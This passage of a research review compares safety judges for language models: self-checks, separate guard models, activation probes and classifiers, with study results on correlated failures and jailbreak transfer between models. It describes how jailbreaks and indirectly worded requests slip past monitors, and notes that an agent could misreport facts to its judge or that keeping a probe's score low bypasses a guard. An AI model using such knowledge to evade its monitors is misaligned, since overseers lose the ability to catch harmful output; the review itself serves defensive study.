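A developer can also give the judge more information without giving it more of the attacker's text. After Apollo Research's first round of attacks on auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the judge mainly by giving it more facts about the computer it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Software can look up such facts directly, so the agent can't misreport them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the updated judge caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic added new rules about sharing data at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement.

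### Giving the judge a different task

Ding and colleagues' models, which recognised most of the jailbreaks they obeyed, are good evidence that changing the task weakens step 2.

The judges in Claude Code and Chrome have a task even less like the generator's. They decide whether the user wanted an action, which is separate from whether the action is harmful in general. Deleting old branches of a code project is routine if the user asked for it but damaging if the agent misunderstood. These judges catch mistakes that a check for harmful content would pass, but they also make errors about consent, which account for most of auto mode's examined misses.

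One run of the model could summarise the answer, or infer what request might have produced it, and a chat judge could then assess that text in a separate run of the same model. Text that the attacker planted in the answer to mislead a judge would be less likely to reach the second run, although the first run would still read it. A summary might also leave out the details that make an answer dangerous. Inferring the request would not solve the problem of the household products, because the list suggests a safety question at least as strongly as a malicious one.

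A developer could also ask the model to repeat the answer in a new conversation and treat a refusal as a judgment that the answer is harmful. This check relies on the same refusal training that the jailbreak defeated, but the new conversation would not include the jailbreak unless the answer contained it. The check also requires the model to refuse to repeat harmful text but reliably repeat harmless text on the same subjects.

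### Training a copy as a guard

A developer can also copy the generator and train the copy to classify prompts or answers. The copy can read the same text as the generator, so it need not lose any information, but it may be reliable only for the kinds of harm in its training data. Training also changes the copy's weights, which weakens step 1. How far this separates the copy from the generator depends on how much of the network changes.

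In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several versions of this idea on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained guards to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 artificial examples, half of them harmless. For some guards they retrained the whole network, and for others only its last layers. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from Claude 3.5 models.

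Retraining only the final layer worked almost as well as retraining the whole network. It also matched a separate, smaller guard that needed about a quarter of the large model's computation. Retraining more layers (the last 2, 4, 8 or 16) brought no clear improvement.

The final-layer guard adds little computation because it reuses the generator's work up to that layer, but this also gives it little independence from the generator. If a prompt hid the harm from the earlier layers, the last layer would have nothing to detect, however well the developer had trained it. The experiment did not include such an attack, because the testers who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other Claude models and didn't know about these guards. It therefore shows that a retrained copy can recognise many prompts that jailbroke a related generator, but it doesn't measure how often the copy would fail together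 with its own generator.

### Reading the activations instead of asking

A probe uses the generator's weights and even its original run, so it doesn't weaken steps 1 and 3. It relies on step 2 being false for the model's internal signals, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest it sometimes is. The probe loses no context, but it outputs only a score and, unlike a judge that writes out its verdict, it can't reason about an unfamiliar case.

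Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. In one, they gave the model each prompt and asked for a verdict. In the other, they trained probes on the activations the model produces when it processes a prompt. The table shows the probe they chose for further work, which looks for short stretches with high scores, and a simple one that averages over the whole prompt.

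| Test prompts | Asking the model | Chosen probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| *Harmful prompts missed* | | | |
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Requests built up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
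| Published jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Prompting the model and probing its activations failed on different kinds of prompt, even though both methods used the same weights. The chosen probe missed about a quarter as many of the published jailbreaks as the prompted model did, but twice as many of the stories. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, letting the probe decide the clear cases and prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash on the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

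The simple probe missed nearly every request inside a very long prompt because its averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. A probe can therefore miss information that is present in the activations, so its failure does not prove that the jailbreak removed that information.

These tests cover only prompts, and for most rows the paper does not report whether the generator would have complied. The results on the stories come closest to a conditional miss rate, because an automated grader checked that the model's answers to them were harmful.

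Other designs both prompt the model and read its activations. Cunningham and colleagues added a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and read the activations at that point instead of letting the model reply. This probe did about as well as one that used no question and tracked a running average through the prompt. Fu and colleagues use a classifier to interrupt answers that reveal private information, then tell the same model, in the same conversation, to rewrite the passage. Their detection does not depend on the model's stated verdict, but the rewrite still depends on the model following the new instruction, and the model may have been manipulated.

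#### Anthropic's probe on questions and answers

Anthropic tested a probe that follows the whole exchange, using activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded despite the probe, measured on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers. The probe did better than a small guard model and almost as well as one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

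The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku guard's scores than the two guard models' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than combining the two guards. This may be because both guards work from the text, while the probe works from what the generator computes as it processes that text. These results are good evidence that a probe can complement a separate judge. But the correlation is between judges, so it does not show whether the probe fails when the generator does.

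In the deployed version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku guard. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. It refused 0.05% of real queries in a month-long trial. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Anthropic had found that the 2025 version refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations.

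Human testers made about 198,000 attempts against this system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The Haiku guard reads only what the probe passes on, so an attacker who kept the probe's score low would have bypassed the guard. The result is therefore evidence that the probe itself is hard for people to defeat. One vulnerability is too small a sample to show that the system is more robust than the exchange classifier.

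The result contrasts with that of the probe on Vicuna, which blocked none of the attacked prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. The two probes were trained differently, read different models and faced different attacks. Anthropic's testers were people working through the ordinary interface, while an automated search tuned the prompts against Vicuna's probe. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini, say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

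## How far different models share the same weaknesses

A developer who replaces a self-check with a check by another model hopes that the two models fail on different cases. Most research on whether models fail differently compares their wrong answers to exam questions, because public leaderboards hold such answers for hundreds of models. A smaller body of work compares which jailbreaks succeed against which models. The two kinds of evidence should be considered separately, because two models can make the same factual mistakes without being vulnerable to the same manipulation.

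### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm supplied 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

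On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Almost every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance.

Some of the closest matches have an obvious cause. Two of Meta's models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Others are harder to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects them. A developer who buys a judge from another company could therefore get something close to a copy of the generator.

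In a regression across all the pairs on Hugging Face's leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average partner about 5 points more often, and the effect was stronger if both models were accurate. By this measure, a strong judge shares more of a strong generator's mistakes than a weak judge does.

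The 60% figure has no direct counterpart in safety judging. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they are both wrong. A yes-or-no judge can be wrong about a harmful answer in only one way, so two judges that both miss it always agree. For such judges, the important number is how often both miss a harmful answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated using one model to mark the others' work. They used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the answer key, so this "judge" passed a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. The simulation shows how a judge can miss errors it shares, although no model actually read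 or assessed another's answers.

### A similarity measure based on shared mistakes

Simple agreement makes accurate models look alike, because both are usually right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

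similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all the questions. The calculation uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice, so a model that narrowly prefers an option counts differently from one that is certain of it. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options and the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, it is

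a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. (Strictly, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option.) Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

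Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine open models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions were correct. The researchers calculated similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them.

Part of that pattern is harmless, since accurate answers should get high marks and accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%.

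Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Similarity here means making the same mistakes. A judge that shares a writer's mistaken belief will mark the mistake as correct, so the bias could arise without any preference. If that is the explanation, a judge from another developer would help only if it didn't hold the same belief. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

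### Predicting shared errors from how models write

A developer choosing a judge wants to know in advance which models err differently, and the company that made a model is a poor guide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from the structure of models' ordinary writing. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, to compare the raw text. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone.

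Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the measurement. They then subtracted the part of the original difference that they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects how the models arrange text. They measured differences in meaning separately, with a standard tool that converts each answer into a list of numbers.

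The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, correcting for the two models' error rates and for wrong answers that are common among models in general.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer errors. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning had almost no correlation with shared errors (−0.019) after controlling for accuracy alone.

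The correlation is weak. It accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the rankings, and on six of the ten benchmarks the estimate taken alone is compatible with no effect. The corrected score for shared errors was 0.167 in the group of most similar pairs and 0.086 in the group of most different pairs, so even models that write very differently made the same mistakes more often than chance. The test is attractive because it needs only harmless prompts, but Tieman and Markou checked it against exam questions, not against harmful answers that a judge has to catch.

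### The effective number of voters

Correlated errors also limit what a developer gains by asking several models and averaging their answers. Suppose N voters have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent voters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

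independent voters. This equals N if ρ is 0 and 1 if ρ is 1. As the group grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of voters is ever worth more than two.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for four small open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Repeated runs of one model, which differ only because models choose their words partly at random, had an average error correlation of 0.68. Runs of two different models had a correlation of 0.40.

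By the formula, ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent voters, and ten different models about 2.2. The figure for different models is extrapolated from pairs, since the test included only four models. Begin and colleagues also had groups of 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than the 70% of a single copy.

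Copies of one model erred more independently when given different instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing Llama with Qwen 2.5 lowered it to 0.40. On these questions, changing the instructions produced most of the reduction that adding a second model did, which is mildly encouraging for self-checks.

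Large commercial models can have highly correlated errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because the error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened. If an event had a 50% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters would both say 50% and both be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictable events are only part of the explanation, although the human figures come from other research.

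### Why the voting formula does not fit a judge that can block

In a majority vote, a judge that catches a harmful answer can be outvoted. If any judge can block an answer, a harmful one reaches the user only if every judge misses it. The miss rate then depends on how often all the judges fail together, which the variance of their average doesn't measure.

If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.40, the joint-breach formula predicts that both will miss 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.09, or 4.6%, of them. Adding the second judge therefore cuts misses by more than half, even though the voting formula counts the pair as only 1.4 voters. With a correlation of 0.68, as between copies of one model, both miss 7.1%, which is a smaller but still useful improvement. The second judge also adds false alarms, because each judge can block harmless answers that the other would have passed.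 A vote among several judges would overrule some of these mistakes.

With three or more judges, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to calculate the joint miss rate. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and every pair has a correlation of 0.40, all three could miss anywhere from 0 to 4.6%, depending on how much the pairs' shared misses overlap. Testers have to run all the judges on the same harmful answers and count the ones they all miss.

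In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 imaginary firms picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, all 20 firms would have rejected the same applicant only 0.3% of the time. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm. Some of this agreement may not be shared error, because good rankings should agree on applicants who are plainly unsuitable. Still, the simulation shows that multiplying the firms' individual rejection rates can greatly underestimate how often they all reject the same applicant.

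### How much agreement is too much

Researchers need a baseline for how much models should agree before they can say that models agree too much. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of this baseline largely determines the result. The baselines used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues do not account for some questions being harder than others.

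Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, using a model from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting this statistical model counts as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item to keep the information in wrong answers. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement on both leaderboards, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

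That result may not undermine the earlier findings, because the new baseline can hide real overlap. Nobody knows how hard a question truly is, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the answers of the models they were studying. When they included only OpenAI's models from Helm, the excess agreement among those models disappeared, because questions that all of them got wrong were treated as hard. The excess agreement returned as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. Overlap is therefore hardest to measure when all the available models are alike.

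Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone can't determine how much of the agreement is excessive. An analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

This objection does not account for all the overlap on Hugging Face's leaderboard. When Jo and colleagues described each model by two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained. The clusters matched the models' origins, such as their developer and family, and Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share errors for reasons other than difficulty. They reach no conclusion about Helm, where the models may be independent or may be too similar for the method to tell.

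Comparing pairs of models with each other is also more reliable than comparing them with chance. A hard question is hard for two models whether or not they share a developer, so difficulty is less likely to explain why pairs from the same developer agree more. The finding about accuracy is less secure, because two very accurate models will both be marked wrong mainly on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option, or on questions where both models are right and the answer key is wrong.

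A bad answer that two judges both miss does the developer the same damage whatever the baseline, but the baseline matters for predicting whether a third judge would have caught it.

### Jailbreaks that work on more than one model

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when this happens. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on a public set of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and an automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

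To compare two models' internal representations, the researchers gave both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their activations about four-fifths of the way through each network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. Two models are similar by this measure if their lists overlap, meaning they treat the same prompts as alike. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

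The next test was how well a jailbreak prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on the other. The prediction was always good for pairs with very similar representations. It varied for dissimilar pairs, some of which also shared many weaknesses. The link between similarity and shared weaknesses was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity therefore suggests that two models share weaknesses, but low similarity does not guarantee that they resist different jailbreaks.

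They scored this prediction by AUROC, which does not measure the share of jailbreaks that carried over. Some jailbreaks also work better than others against nearly every model, which would raise the score for pairs of unrelated models too.

An experiment gives better evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer. Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate a model from another family, using only that model's answers to harmless requests. The representations became more similar in all three pairs, with the overlap rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one of them. Jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated. A developer who trains a small judge on a large generator's answers may therefore make the two vulnerable to more of the same prompts.

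### Twins and same-recipe pairs

The models in that comparison differed in size, data, developer and safety training all at once, so the comparison can't show which kind of relationship between models matters most. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these factors using 150 models of 1 billion parameters each.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, starting from random weights. Post-training follows and includes safety training. Chang and colleagues took 25 collections of pretraining text, which they call data recipes, and for each recipe used three base models from separate pretraining runs. They gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced three kinds of pair:

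- *Twins* come from the same base model and differ only in the order of their post-training examples.
- *Same-recipe pairs* come from separate pretraining runs on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of text.
- *Cross-recipe pairs* come from separate pretraining runs on different data.

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the guard model WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Chang and colleagues calculated how closely two models' non-refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also counted how many of the prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten worked as reliably on the other.

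| Kind of pair | Correlation between non-refusal rates | Reliable jailbreaks that also worked reliably on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same-recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Cross-recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Twins had nearly identical weaknesses. Pretraining the two models separately lowered the correlation between their weaknesses considerably, and changing the data as well lowered it only a little more. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The pattern also wasn't specific to one set of safety examples, because the difference between twins and same-recipe pairs was almost unchanged when the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe.

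Even repeating a pretraining run exactly did not reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues retrained one base model from the same starting weights, with the text in the same order. Tiny differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic made the new runs diverge. Models from the original and repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to that of a same-recipe pair than to that of twins.

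The paper's title suggests a stronger result than some of these numbers support. On the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, a same-recipe partner failed about 93% as often as that model, and a cross-recipe partner about 92% as often. Much of this overlap probably comes from jailbreaks and requests that work against almost any model. When Chang and colleagues removed the average strength of each jailbreak template and each request, in a subset where they could estimate both, the gap in correlation between twins and same-recipe pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Twins share specific weaknesses that models from separate runs mostly don't.

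#### Human labels and the automated judge

The automated judge made many mistakes, usually by labelling a refusal as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, compared with 28% after correction with human labels. Such mistakes could make twins look more similar than they are, because twins write almost the same answers and so tend to receive the same wrong label.

To check this, two of the researchers hand-labelled 1,200 answers from four models to 100 prompts. The correlation was 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for same-recipe pairs with the human labels, compared with 0.773 and 0.570 with the automated judge's labels on the same answers. All four figures are lower than those in the table because they are based on three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

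Twins were more alike under both sets of labels, with a gap of 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the automated judge's labels. The 95% interval for the gap with human labels, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero, so the judge's mistakes did not create the difference on these four models. However, the sample is too small to rule out that those mistakes made the difference look much larger.

#### What this implies for judges from the same family

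Models in the same "family" can be related in ways that seem to differ greatly in importance. A guard model built on the generator's own base model, as Llama Guard 3 is when it screens Llama 3.1, shares the generator's pretraining run. A smaller model that the same developer pretrained separately shares roughly the same training recipe, and among Chang and colleagues' models a shared recipe added little to the overlap. A developer worried about shared weaknesses therefore has more reason to check whether the judge and the generator come from the same pretraining run than whether one company trained both on similar data.

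Outsiders often can't find this out. Companies also commonly train smaller models to imitate their larger ones, and Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that imitation gives separately pretrained models some of the weaknesses that twins share.

The parallel is also inexact for both kinds of pair. Twins went through the same safety training, while a guard model learns to classify text instead of answering it, so it may have less in common with its generator than twins have with each other. The cross-recipe pairs also had the same architecture and safety training, so a developer can't use their correlation of 0.779 to estimate the overlap with another company's model, which could well be lower. Chang and colleagues tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters, although they found the same gap at 150 million and 300 million.

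### The same role and different roles

Almost all of these measurements compare two models on the same task, for example by checking whether they give the same wrong answers to exam questions or comply with the same jailbreaks. A judge that misses a harmful answer is failing at a different task from the generator that wrote it, and models that share weaknesses in one task may not share them in the other.

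*SDGO* tested each model as both generator and judge on the same jailbreaks, and its results suggest that a jailbreak which makes a model produce harmful output often doesn't stop that model from recognising the harm. The correlation between a model's failures in the two roles ranged from −0.07 to 0.22. For Chang and colleagues' twins, whose weights are not identical, the correlation reached 0.984 when both acted as generators. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because the twins' correlation uses rates averaged over many answers and corrected for noise. But the contrast is large enough to make it doubtful that a jailbreak which works on two generators would also stop either of them from recognising the harm when asked to judge.

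Goel and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, because their judges assessed answers written by other models and passed more of the answers from models that shared their mistakes. But the judges were looking for factual errors, and nobody had written a prompt to manipulate the models that produced the answers.

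## What changes when a different model does the judging

A model that replaces a self-check may fail on different cases from the generator, and it may also be better or worse at recognising harm in general. If fewer harmful answers get through after the switch, either difference could be the reason.

### What a fair comparison needs

A test that could tell a developer which judge to use would meet three conditions:

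- All the judges screen the same answers, and those answers come from prompts that breached the generator.
- The testers set every judge to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless material. Otherwise a judge can win just by being stricter.
- The attacker knows equally much about every judge. GPT-4 missed far fewer harmful answers than Vicuna's self-check in Brown and colleagues' tests, but they had tuned the prompts to mislead Vicuna.

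It is hard to show every judge the same answers while giving the attacker equal knowledge of each judge, because an attacker who tailors prompts to each judge will get different answers from the generator. Testers would therefore need two experiments. In the first, the attacker targets only the generator, and every judge screens the same answers. In the second, the attacker gets the same access and the same number of attempts against each complete pipeline, and the testers compare how many requests end in a harmful answer.

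A different judge might do better because it is more capable, not because it is unrelated to the generator. Testers can separate these explanations with a crossed design, in which two judges each score answers from two generators and each judge is related to a different generator. If relatedness matters, each judge should do relatively worse on answers from the generator it is related to, even if one judge is better overall.

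A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison that meets all three conditions. Most studies leave out the self-check, and few match the judges' false-positive rates. Some still allow a crossed comparison.

### Difference and strength

Suppose jailbreaks get a generator to produce 100 harmful answers, and its self-check misses 10 of them. The self-check misses only 5% of harmful answers produced without a jailbreak, so its failures are correlated with the generator's. An unrelated judge misses 20% of harmful answers whether or not a jailbreak produced them, so its failures are independent of the generator's. But it lets through 20 of the 100 answers, twice as many as the self-check, so a developer who can run only one judge should choose the self-check.

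Other numbers reverse the order.

| Self-check's ordinary miss rate | Effect of jailbreaks on that rate | Self-check's conditional miss rate | Unrelated judge's miss rate | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Doubles it | 10% | 20% | Self-check |
| 5% | Multiplies it by 4 | 20% | 20% | Neither |
| 5% | Multiplies it by 6 | 30% | 20% | Unrelated judge |
| 5% | Doubles it | 10% | 8% | Unrelated judge |

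An unrelated judge can outperform the self-check because jailbreaks badly impair the self-check, or just because the judge is good at screening outputs. Only the first reason involves correlated failure.

Independence is more useful to a developer who can run both judges and block an answer if either objects. If the unrelated judge, though weaker, misses only 20% of the ten answers that the self-check missed, 2 of the 100 get past both. If it misses the same ten, it adds nothing, and this can happen even when its failures are independent of the generator's. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, even if the two safeguards' failures are correlated.

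### Judges tested on the requests a model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and wrote three versions of each, from indirect to blunt, that asked for the same thing. Google's Gemma 4 31B had eight attempts at every version. It answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The indirect requests weren't just milder, since two automated graders both found harmful answers to 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer.

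Seven monitors then screened the same requests, each set to flag 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless prompts. Four were guard models from outside Gemma's family. The other three read Gemma's activations: two probes and a version of Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard.

Karne reports how many requests each monitor caught, separately for those Gemma answered and those it refused. The table shows these results as miss rates for the indirect versions, along with the resulting correlation (ρ) between Gemma's failures and each monitor's.

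| Monitor | What it reads | Missed, when Gemma refused | Missed, when Gemma answered | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompt | 37% | 45% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 37% | 53% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompt | 45% | 74% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt | 74% | 96% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's activations | 34% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | Gemma's activations | 33% | 79% | 0.46 |
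| Attention probe | Gemma's activations | 29% | 78% | 0.49 |

On the requests Gemma refused, the three monitors that read its activations missed fewer than any of the guard models. On the requests Gemma answered, the monitors missed more than gpt-oss-safeguard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did. This is fairly direct evidence that a check tied to the generator's weights can lose its advantage in the cases where a developer needs it. A self-check that gives a written verdict might still behave differently.

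Llama Guard 3 shows that being a different model isn't enough. It missed 96% of the requests that Gemma answered, more than any monitor that used Gemma's own activations. (Its correlation of 0.31 isn't comparable with the others, because its high miss rate limits the figure to about 0.43.)

All four guard models also did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, although they share no weights with it. Karne traces much of this to the wording of the requests. Gemma's and Qwen3Guard's internal harmfulness signals were both weaker for indirect requests. To test whether wording affected the guard's verdicts, Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect and blunt requests and added it to the guard's activations, leaving the text unchanged. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated from harmless requests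 raised it to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to bluntness.

Two unrelated models can therefore share a weakness, possibly because their training data links harm with blunt wording in the same way. If so, retraining a judge may help more than replacing it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, and the share it caught of new requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. The best of the other guards had caught 55% in the main test. However, the share of harmless prompts containing violent-sounding words that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.4% to 9%.

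Karne's comparison matched the monitors' false-positive rates and involved no attacker who could exploit any monitor's weaknesses. However, every monitor screened the request rather than the finished answer.

### Judges from the generator's own family

Karne repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the generator, so Qwen3Guard was judging a model from its own family. The table shows how many requests each guard missed, counting only those that the generator refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

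| Guard | Gemma's requests missed | Qwen's requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 44% | 41% |
| WildGuard | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard | 71% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 93% | 90% |

There is no sign that Qwen3Guard overlooks Qwen's failures because the two models belong to the same family. If it did, it should have done relatively worse with Qwen as the generator, but it improved by 9 points while the other guards improved by about 3. The two generators answered different requests, so the improvement itself may mean little.

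A second crossed comparison uses finished answers. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist jailbreaks spread over several messages and had outside judges score their answers. Before this training, Llama Guard 3 rated 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers safe, averaged over five benchmarks, and Qwen3Guard rated 62% safe. For Qwen3-8B's answers, the figures were 66% and 49%. Llama Guard was more lenient than Qwen3Guard by 16 points on Llama's answers and by 17 on Qwen's, so neither guard favoured its own family overall. Without human labels, the scores can't show which guard was right.

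Ma and colleagues also compared outside judges' verdicts with those of the model that wrote the answers, their trained Qwen3-8B, which commits to complying or refusing before it replies. Over 3,738 conversations, the verdicts of six outside judges and the model's own decisions were all positively but only moderately correlated. The model's decisions agreed with the outside judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

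The moderate agreement is mildly encouraging for a self-check, but part of it comes from the design. The model writes its answer to match its decision, so the answer partly reveals the decision to any judge that reads it. Two accurate judges would usually agree, so moderate agreement also implies that at least one judge in each pair makes many errors.

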